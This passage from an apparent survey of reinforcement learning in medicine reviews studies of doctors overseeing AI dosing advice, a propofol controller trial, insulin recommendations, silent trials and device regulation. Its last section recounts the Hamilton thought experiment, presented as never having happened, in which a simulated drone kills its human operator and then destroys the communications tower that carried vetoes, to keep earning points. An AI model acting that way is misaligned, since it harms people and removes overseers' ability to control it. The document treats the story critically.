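In a parallel Air Force programme that also used the X-62A, engineers updated agents from flight data and flew them again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory credits the aircraft's automatic safety cut-offs for making this possible. However, each update creates a new policy, and the earlier flights are only weak evidence about how it will behave. The engineers should at least replay every situation that triggered the filter before the new version flies.

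## People supervising learned systems in first use

A safety filter can enforce only the limits someone has written down. In hospitals, the last check on a learned policy is usually a doctor who reads its advice and decides whether to follow it. The doctor has to notice dangerous advice, often without knowing how the policy arrived at it. Researchers have used simulated patients to test how well doctors notice it. In a few studies, they have let reinforcement learning systems choose or recommend doses for real people.

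### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, then saw doses presented as an AI system's recommendations and could change their prescriptions. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made them dangerous for two of the six patients, such as a large increase in vasopressor for someone whose blood pressure was already high.

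The doctors then said whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone through. The study's abstract reports 92 percent because it also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues argue that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. But doctors asked for help in 40 percent of cases before they saw any advice, so asking does not show that they noticed the danger.

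The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. A real system might give unsafe advice 1 percent of the time. If doctors responded as they did in the study, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 unsafe ones and about 2,870 safe ones, and let 17 unsafe ones through. Fewer than 3 percent of the rejected recommendations would be unsafe, so a hospital could not use a simple count of rejections as an alarm.

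Each doctor had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had rejected the advice then accepted it. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward.

Unsafe advice also affected what doctors prescribed. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' first choices, so moving even slightly towards them changed the dose noticeably. The most influenced doctors tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

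The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had supposedly mattered most. Designers hope that explanations will help doctors recognise bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommended doses. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore found no sign that explanations helped doctors catch unsafe advice, but it was too small to rule that out.

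### Doctors who adjust the advice

In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changes doctors' prescriptions. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each, drawn from a set of 24 patients. Each case came with no advice, the doses that other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a simple explanation.

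The AI Clinician's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice. Adding an explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, as the shift was then 85 millilitres an hour. Other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70, which was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. The experiment included no deliberately unsafe advice and had no agreed correct doses, so it cannot show whether the advice made prescriptions better or worse.

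Clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. For three of the four, the clinicians saw advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers had picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants chose the overall treatment the AI recommended about 42 percent of the time when they saw its advice, and 33 percent when they did not.

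Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed it completely or rejected it, depending on the patient, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, such as giving the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, changing a dose, or waiting an hour or two before starting a drug.

Negotiating, or following only part of a policy's recommendation, is sensible clinical behaviour, but it weakens the evidence from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would fare if clinicians followed the policy fully. A doctor who combines the policy's fluid dose with their own vasopressor dose may give a treatment that matches neither the policy's recommendation nor what the doctor would have given alone, and the estimate does not cover that treatment.

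The participants also noticed a design fault. When the system recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, one said it was "like sprinkling water on her". The designers had set the dose levels by dividing the recorded doses into groups of roughly equal size. Patients received little fluid in most four-hour steps, which probably explains why the levels were so low. The fault was in the list of available actions, so a different reward would not have fixed it.

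*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested whether AI advice improves decisions. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. Then 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for these cases. They received one of three kinds of AI advice for most cases and no advice for one. The advice came from a model that ranked treatments by the risk of death, estimated from similar past patients. The table shows how often the physicians chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

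| Advice | Optimal if always followed | Optimal in practice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| None | | 47.1% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it, and these nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away. The improvement from 47.1 percent without advice to 56.3 percent with it was not statistically significant.

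The physicians did not always correct the advice, however. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent without advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the system wrongly recommended against a good treatment, they chose it less often.

The same model had scored better than clinicians overall on old records, but it lost this advantage in complex cases, by several measures of complexity. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would not know that the model is weakest in the cases where doctors most want help.

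Decision support can give doctors information without recommending a treatment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied eight kinds of information, including unusual features of a case and what other clinicians had done. They interviewed six intensive-care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud. Some kinds of information helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, for example, while others led them to consider alternatives. Such information might help a doctor question a bad recommendation, but a hospital would need to test that with deliberately unsafe advice.

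### A propofol controller in fifteen volunteers

A controller that runs a drug pump acts too often for a doctor to approve each dose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2014) tested one on 15 healthy volunteers in an operating room at Stanford. Every five seconds, the controller chose one of 15 infusion rates for propofol, an intravenous anesthetic, to keep the volunteer at a target depth of unconsciousness.

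It measured that depth with the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from electrical activity in the brain. Fully awake people score close to 100. The reward was

$$r_{t+1}=-\,|B_t-B_{\text{target}}|$$

where $B_t$ is the smoothed index at step $t$. High doses of propofol can also suppress breathing and disturb the circulation, but the reward had no term for either, and the controller received no measurements of them. It was therefore outcome-blind to two of the drug's main dangers.

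The reward also penalizes readings above and below the target equally. With a target of 40, readings of 30 and 50 both score −10. A reading of 30 means the patient has had too much of the drug, and the controller can only stop the pump and wait for the body to clear it.

The index is an imperfect proxy because muscle activity and pain can change it. A controller rewarded only for the index will tend to give more propofol when pain raises the index, but propofol does not relieve pain, and the patient needs a painkiller instead. To imitate surgery, the researchers applied an electrical stimulus to each volunteer's thigh. The index rose clearly in five volunteers at the deeper target and in eight at the lighter one.

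People provided the safety checks that the reward left out. An anaesthetist started the controller, and staff monitored each volunteer's vital signs to the usual professional standard. The volunteers were aged 18 to 45 and were not having surgery, which made a dangerous reaction less likely than in ordinary patients.

Earlier pilot tests on volunteers had revealed a different fault, in the measurements and their timing rather than the reward. The control oscillated because of noise in the index, the filtering of the signal, and the delay before propofol takes effect. The researchers found this fault only after people had been exposed to it, and fixed it by changing how the controller processed its inputs. They trained the revised controller on 50 million simulated sessions, then tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with varying responses to the drug.

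In the main study, the goal was to keep the index within five points of the target 80 percent of the time. Across the 15 volunteers, the controller averaged about 84 percent at a target of 60 but only about 64 percent at the deeper target of 40. It did worst with a volunteer who had a cold and coughed heavily, staying in range 28 percent of the time at the deeper target. Another session was cut short because someone had set up the pump incorrectly after changing a syringe. The performance criteria measured only the index, not how often the anaesthetist intervened, so the results are evidence of the controller's accuracy but not of its safety without supervision.

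More recent work on propofol has mostly been done in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) lists three newer reinforcement learning controllers, one of which also controls the painkiller remifentanil. Their developers tested all three only on simulated patients.

### Insulin advice for sixteen patients

Insulin injections leave a doctor time to review each dose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained it on the records of 12,981 patients. They rewarded it for good glucose levels in a model of the patient and kept its doses close to those clinicians had given.

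The researchers introduced the system in stages. In a blinded comparison on 80 old cases from 40 patients, its doses were closer to an expert panel's than junior doctors' doses were, but not as close as senior doctors'. Doctors then reviewed 40 of its dosing plans at the bedside. Finally, 16 patients in Shanghai received doses based on its advice for up to five days in 2022. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation.

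The doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed help. Patients spent just over 1 percent of the time below 3.9 mmol/L at both the start and the end.

These results are encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group. When planning it, Wang and colleagues assumed that glucose would fall by 2.5 mmol/L, based on published results and on earlier patients whose insulin doses were adjusted by clinicians. The observed fall was also 2.5 mmol/L, so the trial is not evidence that the system controls glucose better than doctors do. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). The patients also ate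 standard meals at regular times and had no exercise or surgery scheduled, which removed several common causes of dangerous glucose changes.

The results also come from the doctors and the system working together. The doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten. No patient received those doses, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been harmful.

When the doctors in the earlier bedside review repeated it after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5 percent of its plans, up by nearly a third. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. This trust is useful if the system is good, but it may also mean that doctors check the advice less carefully.

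The reward does not distinguish mild from severe low blood sugar, a weakness that the trial was unlikely to expose. Each glucose reading scores between −1 and 1, and every reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) scores −1. A reading of 65, which a snack can usually correct, therefore scores the same as a reading of 30, which can cause a seizure. Without discounting, one reading of 30 and one ideal reading total 0, while two readings of 65 total −2, so the far more dangerous pair scores higher.

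Fox and colleagues' risk score avoids this problem because it rises steeply as glucose falls. Wang and colleagues' system kept its doses close to clinicians', which probably limited the effect, and the published results show no harm from it. Anyone who knows the dangers of low blood sugar could find the weakness by reading the formula, without putting a patient at risk.

Evidence from patients is even scarcer for sepsis. Nagendran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. A May 2026 review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most of the data on reinforcement learning and similar methods for choosing fluid doses still came from old records.

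### Silent trials

Before a hospital uses a system's advice, it can run a silent trial. The system receives live patient data and logs its advice, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see it. Researchers can then check the advice without affecting anyone's care.

A silent trial is good at finding faults that cleaned-up research data can hide, such as laboratory results that arrive late or in the wrong units. It can also show how often a policy gives extreme advice. Suppose a policy makes, on average, one dangerous recommendation per 1,000 and advises on 20 patients every four hours. After 25 days, the log will contain 3,000 recommendations, with a 95 percent chance that at least one is dangerous. Someone still has to recognise it. Clinicians could list dangerous decisions in advance, as they did for the AI Clinician, and have a program search the log for them.

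The live-data check at the Yokkaichi chemical plant was similar, although not fully silent, because the operators saw the controller's instructions.

Patients in a silent trial receive only the treatment their doctors choose. If the policy would have given more fluid at noon, the trial cannot show what the patient's blood pressure would have been at four o'clock. It also cannot show how staff will react to the advice. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it. A silent trial could not have measured that effect, because an alert can harm patients only through what staff do in response.

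### What medical device rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A controller that runs a propofol pump cannot qualify, because it doses the patient directly. To test a device that poses a significant risk, researchers need approval from both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics committee.

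The exemption assumes that clinicians will use the stated basis to judge the advice. The eye-tracking study gives some reason to doubt this, since doctors who saw unsafe advice looked mostly at the doses and not the explanations. The study was small, but a manufacturer could run a similar test with its own software before claiming that doctors can review the advice independently.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the risk class of software that informs treatment depends on the worst harm a wrong decision could cause. If that harm is death, the software generally falls into the highest class. Festor and colleagues note that even systems that only give advice need rigorous testing and audits by notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess devices in Europe.

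The EU's AI Act covers the reward more directly, requiring developers of high-risk systems to document what each system is designed to optimise for. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In late 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices. Even with such documentation, someone with clinical knowledge has to read it and ask which harms it omits.

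### Why the public record says little about injuries

Public databases cannot show how often reinforcement learning controllers have injured people. The FDA's database of device problems, for example, describes the device and what happened, but has no field for how the manufacturer trained the software. A reader might learn from a report that an insulin pump gave too much insulin, but not whether a learned policy chose the dose. The FDA also warns that the reports are incomplete and cannot be used to calculate how often a problem occurs.

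Many of these systems are also research prototypes. If one harms a volunteer, the researchers report it to their ethics committee and the trial's sponsor, and the public may hear of it only if the researchers publish. Chemical companies have to report serious accidents, but not every time an operator switches off a controller that is behaving strangely. The absence of known injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially when so few learned controllers are in use.

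The best-known story of a learned system attacking a person describes events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator could veto each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the vetoes.

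News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that he was describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. The story illustrates how a penalty for one harmful act can leave another unpenalized, but it is not evidence about how real controllers behave, because none was trained.
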